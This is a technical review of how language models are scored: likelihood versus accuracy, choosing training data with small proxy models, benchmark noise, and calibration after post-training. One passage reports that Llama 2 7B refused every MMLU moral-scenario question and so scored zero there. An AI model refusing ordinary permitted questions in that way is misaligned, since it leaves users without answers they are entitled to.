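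$$\text{gain} = C \left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\delta} \left(\frac{D/N}{10}\right)^{-\zeta} \ln\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{R}{10^9}\right)$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens in the collection and $C$ and $\eta$ are constants. If $\delta$ is positive, smaller models gain more. If $\zeta$ is positive, models with less training text per parameter gain more.

Small and lightly trained models gained most by perplexity on five of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, where both exponents were positive. Large and heavily trained models gained most by the error rate on all six, where both exponents were negative. On ARC Challenge, for example, $\zeta$ was 0.16 for perplexity and −0.82 for errors. If one of two equally large models is trained on ten times as much text, then according to the fitted curves, retrieval lowers its perplexity by only 0.69 times as much as the other's, but its error rate by 6.6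 times as much. CommonsenseQA was the only benchmark without a reversal, since larger models gained more on it by either metric.

The Brier score agreed with the error rate on five of the six benchmarks. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the calculation includes the wrong options, before the model's probabilities are reduced to a single choice. Retrieved passages can make every option more likely, since they often discuss the same subject. In a small model, they might raise the correct option from 0.001 to 0.004 and a wrong option from 0.002 to 0.008, which quadruples the likelihood of the correct answer but leaves its share of the two options' combined probability at one third. In a larger model, the correct option might rise by only half, from 0.10 to 0.15, while the wrong option falls from 0.12 to 0.10, so that the model now answers correctly.

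Perplexity probably exaggerates the small models' advantage. If retrieval lowers the loss by 0.1 in two models, a perplexity of 4 falls by 0.38 and a perplexity of 2 by 0.19. The weaker model seems to gain twice as much, although the likelihood of the correct answer has grown by the same factor in both. This effect can't explain why the Brier score and the error rate favour the larger models, but a comparison based on loss might have shown a smaller reversal.

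The error rate is the measure to follow for a developer who cares about correct answers, and Singh and colleagues limited their claims about performance to it and the Brier score. They still used perplexity for most of their analysis, partly because accuracy sometimes barely differed between models. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the models had to write the answer, the error rate hardly changed from one model to the next, but the perplexity of the correct answer fell, most of all in the small models.

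## Choosing training data with small models

Developers have to choose the text to train a large model on. They might be choosing between two versions of the same web crawl, one filtered more strictly than the other. Training a large model on each would cost too much, so they train small models instead and assume that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. They only need to rank the datasets correctly, which is easier than forecasting the large model's score. But on many tests, small models do little better than guessing. If they all get about 26% on a four-option exam, their accuracy gives developers no reason to prefer any of the datasets.

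### A test with 25 datasets

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small models correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. Some datasets were public collections such as C4 and FineWeb, and others were variants, for instance without program code or with only the top 10% of pages according to a quality filter. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest.

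The researchers ranked the datasets by the accuracy of the largest models on ten multiple-choice tests, averaged over the three seeds, and treated this ranking as the correct one. They then counted how many pairs of datasets the small models put in the same order. If $\hat{y}$ is a dataset's score with the small model and $y$ its score with the large one, then

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(A,B) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sign}(\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B) = \text{sign}(y_A - y_B)\right]$$

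where $P$ is the set of all pairs. Suppose the large models score 60%, 58% and 55% on three datasets, and the small ones 31%, 33% and 30%. The small models get the first pair wrong and the other two right, so decision accuracy is 67%. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, and a random ranking gets half of them right on average. The standard deviation of a random ranking is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between metrics on one test means little.

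Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the target's compute, ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small model sizes and extending it to the target, but none did better for the same compute. In principle, a curve should have an advantage because it can show that one dataset will overtake another. The curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

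Some tests were much more useful than others. Accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave a fairly reliable ranking with a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the target model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short text, gave no useful ranking until the models reached a certain size. Ranking by accuracy on BoolQ was no better than guessing, except with partly trained copies of the largest models.

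### Four substitutes for accuracy

Magnusson and colleagues tried replacing the small models' accuracy with four continuous metrics, but still ranked the large models by accuracy. They calculated all four metrics from the probabilities a model gives to the text of the answer options, adjusted for length. The table shows the metrics for two invented small models on one question. Model A gives the correct option a probability of 0.020 and the wrong ones 0.030, 0.006 and 0.004. Model B gives the correct option 0.010 and the wrong ones 0.008, 0.004 and 0.003.

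| Metric | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Total probability | Sum over all the options | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Normalised correct probability | Correct probability divided by total probability | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Margin | Correct probability minus that of the likeliest wrong option | −0.010 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option is the likeliest | 0 | 1 |

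Model A is ahead on the first two metrics and Model B on the rest, which all penalise probability on wrong options. In the experiment, the first two, correct probability and total probability, predicted the final ranking at least as well as any other metric at most small sizes, and they did better on five of the ten tests. Likelihood metrics correctly predicted more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, using 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly the amount needed to train a model with 10 million parameters.

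Using probability instead of accuracy helped most on the programming tests. Small models almost never write a working program, so ranking datasets by the models' accuracy was little better than chance. Ranking them by the probability the models gave to a correct program raised decision accuracy to about 80%.

The success of total probability is odd, because it counts the wrong options as much as the right one. The researchers suggest that it shows whether a model was trained on much text about the test's subject. If so, a small model's likelihoods are useful partly because they reflect what is in the dataset, even if the model can't yet use that information to answer questions.

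### Why accuracy catches up

Likelihood's advantage didn't last as the small models approached the target size. On the tests where it had helped, the decision accuracy of correct probability and total probability stayed about the same as the small models grew, and sometimes fell. Accuracy, margin and normalised probability started out worse but improved, and they tended to overtake the likelihood metrics once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute.

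This is what one would expect if likelihood has little noise but measures slightly the wrong thing, while accuracy measures the right thing with more noise. Suppose likelihood puts 80% of dataset pairs in the right order at every model size. The other 20% rank differently by likelihood than by accuracy, perhaps because of how the datasets affect the probabilities of the wrong options. Accuracy has no such limit, but its noise can hide the gap between two datasets. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation twice the gap, accuracy gets the order right 69% of the time. This rises to 84% when the standard deviation equals the gap and 98% when it is half the gap.

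Few developers will run comparisons large enough for accuracy to be the better measure, because comparing ten datasets with runs at a tenth of the final compute takes as much compute as training the final model. The target in this experiment, though, is a model with only one billion parameters. By the usual estimate, the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 1,500 times as much compute as the largest models in *DataDecide*. The experiment can't show whether the ranking at one billion parameters would hold at that scale.

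### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to tell in advance, with little compute, whether a test is useful for such decisions. They define the signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores of the last few saved copies from a single training run, divided by their mean. If 25 small models score between 28% and 32% with a mean of 30%, the signal is 0.133. If the last copies from one run also average 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 6.7.

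Neighbouring checkpoints from a training run have almost the same parameters, but their scores can still differ noticeably. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points. Across 20 more models, trained with either different starting weights or a different data order, tests with a lot of noise between checkpoints also varied a lot between whole runs.

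Across the multiple-choice tests, neither signal nor noise alone explained much of the variation in decision accuracy, but their ratio explained 63% of it. Heineman and colleagues then replaced each test's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer, which is its loss divided by its length. They used 150-million-parameter models to predict how the 25 datasets would rank at one billion parameters. They also fitted scaling curves to small models to forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the results, with those for the usual score (accuracy, exact match or the share of working programs) before the arrow and those for bits per byte after it.

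| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 2.1% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55.0% → 80.0% | 0.4% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
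| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7% → 65.7% | 3.6% → 5.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.6 → 2.5 | 64.7% → 55.0% | 67.1% → 12.9% |

The paper reports higher decision accuracy on 90.0% of the 30 benchmarks and lower forecast error on 73.3%. Its detailed results differ slightly. Decision accuracy rose on 25 benchmarks, did not change on ARC Easy and AutoBencher (a test written by a language model), and fell on CommonsenseQA, PIQA and BIG-Bench Hard, so the 90.0% includes the two ties. Forecast error rose on SQuAD, Jeopardy, AutoBencher, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, PIQA and BoolQ. It fell on the other 23 benchmarks, or 76.7%, whereas the reported 73.3% would be 22.

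A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee high decision accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell slightly. Bits per byte evidently measured the small models very precisely, but the large models ranked in a different order. On BoolQ, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 64.8, but decision accuracy reached only 62.3%.

The forecast errors are harder to interpret, because even a small miss gives a large relative error when the true value is close to zero. In a similar fit, the forecast for SQuAD missed by only 0.05 bits per byte, but the true value was about 0.15, so the relative error was 32%. For the same reason, the usual score looks bad on difficult mathematics, with a relative error of 539% on one set of altered school problems.

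A more serious limitation of these figures as evidence for likelihood is that Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy ranks the small models and the large ones by the same metric. The 90.0% for Minerva MATH therefore measures how well bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at one billion, not how well it predicts which large model will solve more problems. The forecasts have the same limitation, since one column gives the error in predicting a loss and the other the error in predicting a score.

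*DataDecide* kept the large models' accuracy as the target, so its results show how well small models' likelihood predicts it. The predictions were good on the programming tests. On Minerva MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they were little better than guessing, and more than 80% were correct only when the researchers switched the target to likelihood too. Likelihood may still choose good data for mathematics, because the large models, with one billion parameters, solve so few of these problems that their accuracy may not rank the datasets reliably either. Finding out would require training much larger models on the rival datasets.

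Accuracy gets less noisy on hard tests as models get better at them. Heineman and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the usual scores for larger models, calculating the signal from other developers' models with similar compute. The ratio rose from 2.3 at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.3 at 7 billion on Minerva MATH, and from 0.9 to 5.1 on MBPP. On easy tests, it fell once most models did well on them. On SocialIQA, for example, it dropped from 8.7 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion.

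Developers can also reduce the noise without changing the metric. The researchers averaged scores over the last five checkpoints of both the small models, which had 60 million parameters, and the large ones. For the mean of all 30 benchmarks, this raised the decision accuracy of the usual scores from 62% to 77% and that of bits per byte from 69% to 71%. On most single benchmarks, averaging made little difference to either metric. Dropping noisy parts of a test also helped. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full exam and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

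### How much noise an accuracy score contains

A right-or-wrong score discards the margin and moves in steps of one divided by the number of questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so with one attempt at each, solving one more raises the score by 0.6 points. If the small models for 25 datasets each solve zero, one or two problems, most pairs involve a tie or a difference of a single problem. (In the formula for decision accuracy, a tie between two small models counts as a mistake unless the large models tie too.)

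Sampling adds more noise if the model draws its answers at random. Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from all the questions the test might have contained. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on question $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score from one attempt to the next. The variance of the mean score on $n$ questions is then

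$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first term is the variance from choosing the questions, and the second is the variance from sampling the answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The first term is then 1/12 and the second 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from sampling the answers. With 1,000 questions and one answer per question, the standard error is 1.6 points. Averaging four answers per question divides the second term by four and lowers the standard error to 1.1 points. Using the probability of the correct answer as the score removes the second term and lowers the standard error to 0.9 points.

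Multiple-choice tests usually take the model's most probable option, which removes sampling noise but doesn't reduce the standard error to 0.9 points. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of probabilities, taking the top option rounds every score to 0 or 1. Miller shows that this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error is 1.6 points again.

As with passages of text, comparing two models question by question removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose small models trained on datasets A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and A gets 520 right and B gets 500. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the scores were independent, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose both models get the same 470 questions right, only A gets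 another 50 right, and only B gets another 30. Their results then differ on just 80 questions, so the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points and A's lead is 2.2 standard errors.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* slightly understates the benefit in its example of a variance that falls from 1/6 to 1/9. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so by the paper's own formula the paired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, or 1/12. The mistake carries over to the recommended test size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when the paired difference has a variance of $\omega^2$ per question and there is no sampling noise, a test needs

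$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. The paper arrives at 969 questions for a difference of 3 points, and with 1/12 it would be about 730. A difference of 1 point takes nine times as many, or about 6,500, which is more than most benchmarks have.

These standard errors describe two particular models, but a developer choosing data wants to compare the datasets. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their seed was as high as 2 points of accuracy for some datasets, even at one billion parameters. If it is 1 point for both A and B, it adds 1.4 points of noise to their difference and raises the total standard error to 1.7 points. A's lead of 2 points is then no longer convincing. A longer test doesn't reduce the noise from seeds. Heineman and colleagues found that AutoBencher, with about 33,000 questions, was noisier than a sample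 of 300 questions from ARC Easy.

Repeated runs reduce the noise from random seeds, but they can't correct a setting that biases every run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to study the effect of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the small models used standard learning rates, their ranking of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking. Much lower rates raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three model designs in the study. The main measure was loss on held-out text, so even a smooth metric can give a poor ranking if the small models are trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

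### The wrong text and the right text

The usefulness of loss depends on the text it is computed on. Patel and colleagues found that loss on general web text poorly predicted how finished models rank on difficult reasoning tests. Loss can also be misleading for comparing training datasets, because a model trained on data that resembles the chosen text will get a low loss whether or not it learns anything useful.

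*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) tested models trained on 70% ordinary Python code and a varying mix of other text, including artificial exercises. In some runs, the researchers used the loss on the exercises to choose what the model would train on next. Those models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower at writing programs than models trained on the same overall mixture in fixed proportions. The score was the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 20 attempts. A falling loss on the exercises showed that the model was learning them, which didn't necessarily help with anything else.

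*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) describes rBridge, a method that uses more relevant text. A frontier model writes its reasoning on a test question, and rBridge weights the small model's loss on each token of that reasoning by the frontier model's confidence in the token. Patel and colleagues compared their own measures with rBridge on the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*. They used reasoning written by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and recorded how well small models predicted each token.

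The best of the 80 measures was top-five accuracy, the share of tokens that are among the small model's five most probable, with extra weight on frequent tokens. With this measure, models with 4 million parameters put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Matching that result with the small models' accuracy on the tests themselves took about 10,000 times as much compute. Top-five accuracy also beat rBridge at nearly every compute budget, and it doesn't require the stronger model's probabilities, so a person could write the solutions.

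So top-five accuracy, which only counts hits and misses, did better than a weighted likelihood, even with very small models. The usual objections to accuracy don't apply here because top-five accuracy is measured on every token of a long solution. It therefore changes in much smaller steps than a test score, which has only one result per question. And although a tiny model nearly always guesses on test questions, it can still predict many of the words in the solution to a problem it could never solve.

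The advantage may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. The factor of 10,000 is relative to test accuracy, not to the correct probability, which had already done well in *DataDecide*. The researchers also seem to have picked the best of 80 measures by looking at the final ranking of the same 25 datasets, and a developer with new datasets wouldn't have that ranking. For comparing finished models, the measure they chose most often gave extra weight to rare tokens, not frequent ones, and they say that no single measure works best everywhere. They also haven't tested choosing datasets for difficult reasoning, because no one has published a comparable collection of models for it.

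### What open-model developers do

Published reports on open models show that developers use both metrics, at different stages. The most detailed is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where most of the researchers behind *DataDecide* and *Signal and Noise* also work. The team built two sets of tests. The "Base Easy" set, for models with fewer than about one billion parameters, measures the bits per byte of correct answers. The "Base Main" set uses accuracy and other ordinary scores, and the team used it to make decisions about the final pretraining run and the stage after it.

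To decide how much of each kind of text to use, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. As a rule of thumb, they trained five times as many models as there were kinds of text, so 24 web topics would take 120 models. By the usual estimate, those 120 models together would use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for the 32-billion-parameter model. For each test, the team fitted a formula that predicted bits per byte from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average across the tests, among those that repeated no source more than about four to seven times.

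For web text, the chosen mixture had far more science and software than the web does. Models with one billion parameters trained on this mixture did better by an average of 0.056 bits per byte than models trained on the natural proportions. They did worse on 13 of 54 tasks, never by more than 0.035. This is good evidence that rankings by bits per byte at 30 million parameters also hold at one billion, but weaker evidence that the mixture makes models answer more questions correctly, because the team chose and checked the mixture with the same metric. The search produced different mixtures when the team put more weight on mathematics or programming tests.

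To reduce noise in the ordinary scores, the team also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible, and dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no".

Other projects follow parts of this pattern. Marin, which also develops its models in the open, adopted the Llama 3 tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after it scored better than two others on bits per byte. This is a sensible use of the metric, although *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes testing each new source in short runs with smaller models, with half the text from the new source and half from the mixture used in the previous large run. The Beam team looked at test performance and used sudden spikes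 in the loss to find faulty data.

Reports on finished models still give accuracy. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares its model with OLMo 2 1B, an older model of similar size, on ten multiple-choice tests. For most tests, the evaluators scored both the text of the options and the letter the model picked, and reported the better result. On MMLU they used only letters, and OLMo 2 1B, which had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, got 26.9%, barely better than guessing.

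## Models that write out their answers

People who use a chatbot see only the text it writes. The likelihood of a reference answer is a good guide to that text if the model would start its response with the answer and phrase it the same way. Chatbots often write something else first and phrase the answer differently, so a reference answer can have a low likelihood even when the model gets the question right nearly every time.

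### One answer, many wordings

A correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub". Suppose it gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "a bath" 0.30, "whirlpool bath" 0.02 and "puddle" 0.03. It would name some kind of bath 82% of the time, but its loss on "whirlpool bath" would be 3.9, and its multiple-choice score would be zero because "puddle" has a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

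Holtzman and colleagues saw the same thing with real options. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the answer to a question about the most populous nation in North America, but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher.

Their remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral prompt, while "Canada" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001. The ratio is 400 for "U.S. of A." and 20 for "Canada", so the right answer now scores higher despite its odd wording. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three tests under this rule and two older ones.

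| Test | Total likelihood | Likelihood per token | Ratio to neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Every column uses the same model, but each rule scores highest on one test. The ratio did best on most of the 16 datasets in the study. It did badly on HellaSwag, probably because many wrong options there read strangely on their own, and dividing by an option's own probability removes that clue. On ARC Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases, which total likelihood favours.

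Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason the older rules do worse. They tested this by reversing the questions in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. In the original version of one question, the model chooses a reason why the bar closed. The reversed version compares how well each reason predicts "the bar closed", so the scored text is always the same. As reasons, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, but after the reversal, "the bar closed" scored about −12 with either one.

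The overall results are less convincing than the example. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy with total likelihood was 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while accuracy with the ratio was 74.8% on the originals. Removing the competition recovered only about a quarter of the ratio's advantage, and three models did worse. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may have lowered the scores.

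Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition from other wordings can't change the model's choice if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for all other strings, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

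Evaluators can shrink the outside probability by listing the options in the prompt. With instruction-tuned models and two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed the answer to at most 5% of questions on each of the three datasets in the study. But for two models without instruction tuning, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, listing the options raised the options' total probability and lowered accuracy. So evaluators can largely avoid competition between wordings in multiple-choice tests of chatbots. It remains a problem for answers in free text, where there is no list to put in the prompt.

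### Dividing by length

Long answers are also at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the likelihood. Dividing the loss by the answer's length corrects for this, but which option scores best can depend on whether length is measured in tokens or bytes, as in this invented question about which drink contains caffeine.

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Total loss | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
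|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 1 | 4 | **3.0** | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| H2O | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | **1.4** | 1.40 |
| Black coffee | 2 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 | **0.40** |

Milk has the lowest total loss, and water has the lowest loss per token. Coffee ranks first only when loss is measured per byte. "H2O" has a low loss per token because the tokenizer splits it into three tokens, and the last two are easy to predict from the first.

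EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used program for testing models, reports two of these scores. Its "acc" uses the total and its "acc_norm" divides by bytes. EleutherAI leaves out the per-token score because that depends on the tokenizer. OpenAI used the per-token score for most of its GPT-3 results, but used a ratio like Holtzman's for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. According to EleutherAI, the only reason OpenAI gave was that the ratio improved performance.

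Loss per byte happens to give the right answer here, but it is biased towards options with predictable endings. After "the United States of", for example, the word "America" adds seven letters to the length but almost nothing to the loss. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by tokens may work because tokens are roughly equally frequent, so the number of tokens would crudely estimate how improbable the text is in general. It is safest to use options that need no length correction, as in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, where all the options have the same format and number of tokens.

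### The first token and the written answer

Lettered options avoid most of these problems, since every answer is a single token. The evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defends ranking options by likelihood on the grounds that it gives the same result every time and avoids the risk that a program fails to find the answer in a sentence like "The correct answer is (c)".

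A chatbot may begin its answer to a multiple-choice question with "Sure" instead of a letter, or refuse to answer. The most probable letter at the start of its response may therefore differ from the one it eventually writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two differ. They told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the text.

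| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two accuracy scores can be similar even when many of the answers behind them differ. Mixtral's two scores are only 0.4 points apart, although its answers differed on 9% of questions, because nearly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. These differences matter to someone who wants to know which questions the model can answer, rather than only its average accuracy.

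The prompt also affects the first token more than the written answer. On survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues tried a prompt with a made-up example that ended in "Answer: C". With Llama 2 70B, the first-token method then gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only asked the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its text.

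Llama 2 7B refused to answer every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it scored zero on that subject when Wang and colleagues graded its text. First-token scoring ignores refusals and picks the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. This is useful for studying what the model has learned, but a user would have received no answer.

These models are from 2023, and the mismatches were rarer in the larger ones. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show that newer models can still fail badly. They gave a model a short note and a multiple-choice question, and asked it how many of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The multiple-choice question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and Qwen3 models nearly always followed that instruction first.

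In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. Dividing each of those five probabilities by their sum still produces a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49. The AUC is the chance that a case with a correct answer gets a higher score than a case with a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62.

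Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning sign. Even tiny probabilities can be informative, but the only way to find out is to compare the scores with known results. In another test, models judged whether their own answers were true, and the words "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less on MMLU. Comparing the two words' probabilities still gave an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a trivia test.

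Starting the reply for the model doesn't always make it give the answer next, either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, tried this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the probability that the model would write a plain whole number next was still below 0.0001.

### Sharper distributions after post-training

Pretraining uses the log score, which rewards probabilities that match the data. Much of post-training instead rewards answers that a grader or a person prefers, which does little to keep some probability on alternatives. As a result, accuracy can improve while the likelihood of the correct answer falls.

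Suppose post-training raises a model's accuracy on two-way questions from 60% to 75%, but its confidence from 0.60 to 0.99. Its mean loss then rises from 0.67 to 1.16 because the model is overconfident, even though its answers have improved. A temperature of about 4.2 would lower the confidence to 0.75 and the loss to 0.56, below the base model's 0.67.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning steadily narrowed a small model's probability distribution over first tokens. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reported that Gemma4-31B-it, a post-trained model from Google, gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. The twentieth most probable token had a probability of about 0.0000003. Yet the model solved nearly the same share of problems whichever of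 its top 20 tokens it was forced to start with.

A reference solution that began with the twentieth most likely token would have a loss of about 15 on that token alone, even though the model could solve the problem just as well from there. The base version spread its probability more evenly across first tokens, and its success rate fell as the first token became less likely. The first token's probability therefore carried some information about correctness before post-training, but very little afterward.

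Rescaling can often bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy was below 5 percentage points on every test after recalibration. But rescaling cannot distinguish between questions that have the same raw confidence. In the same paper, GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%.

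Some training also weakens the signal that rescaling relies on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined GRPO, a method that has a model try each problem several times and reinforces the better attempts. GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident in its responses overall and narrowed the gap in average probability between right and wrong responses.

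Training on preferences can lower the likelihood of the answers it is supposed to encourage. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Suppose the better response starts with a log-probability of −20 and the worse one with −21. If training moves them to −25 and −40, the margin grows from 1 to 15, which improves the DPO objective, but the better response becomes about 150 times less likely.

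*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training and test data. The displacement does no harm if the lost probability goes to other good responses, but in some of the experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment* it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Developers of the newest models mostly don't publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The earlier GPT-4 report did include some, and they showed that post-training hurt calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up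 with a model that guesses.

A lower likelihood can also reflect a real loss of ability. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well open models predict people's responses in psychology experiments, using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Post-trained models gave those responses a lower likelihood than their base models did in almost every comparison. For instruction-tuned models the average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

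Binz and colleagues found that the model's top choice matched people's responses less often than before. Sharper distributions alone would not have caused this drop. People make mistakes that post-training teaches a model to avoid, so a model can get better at reasoning tests and worse at predicting how people will do on them.

### Averaging over the reasoning

Many current models write a long piece of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the correct answer immediately after the question is then almost irrelevant, because the model never answers at that point. What matters is the probability of the answer after each possible reasoning text, averaged over the texts the model might write:

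$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

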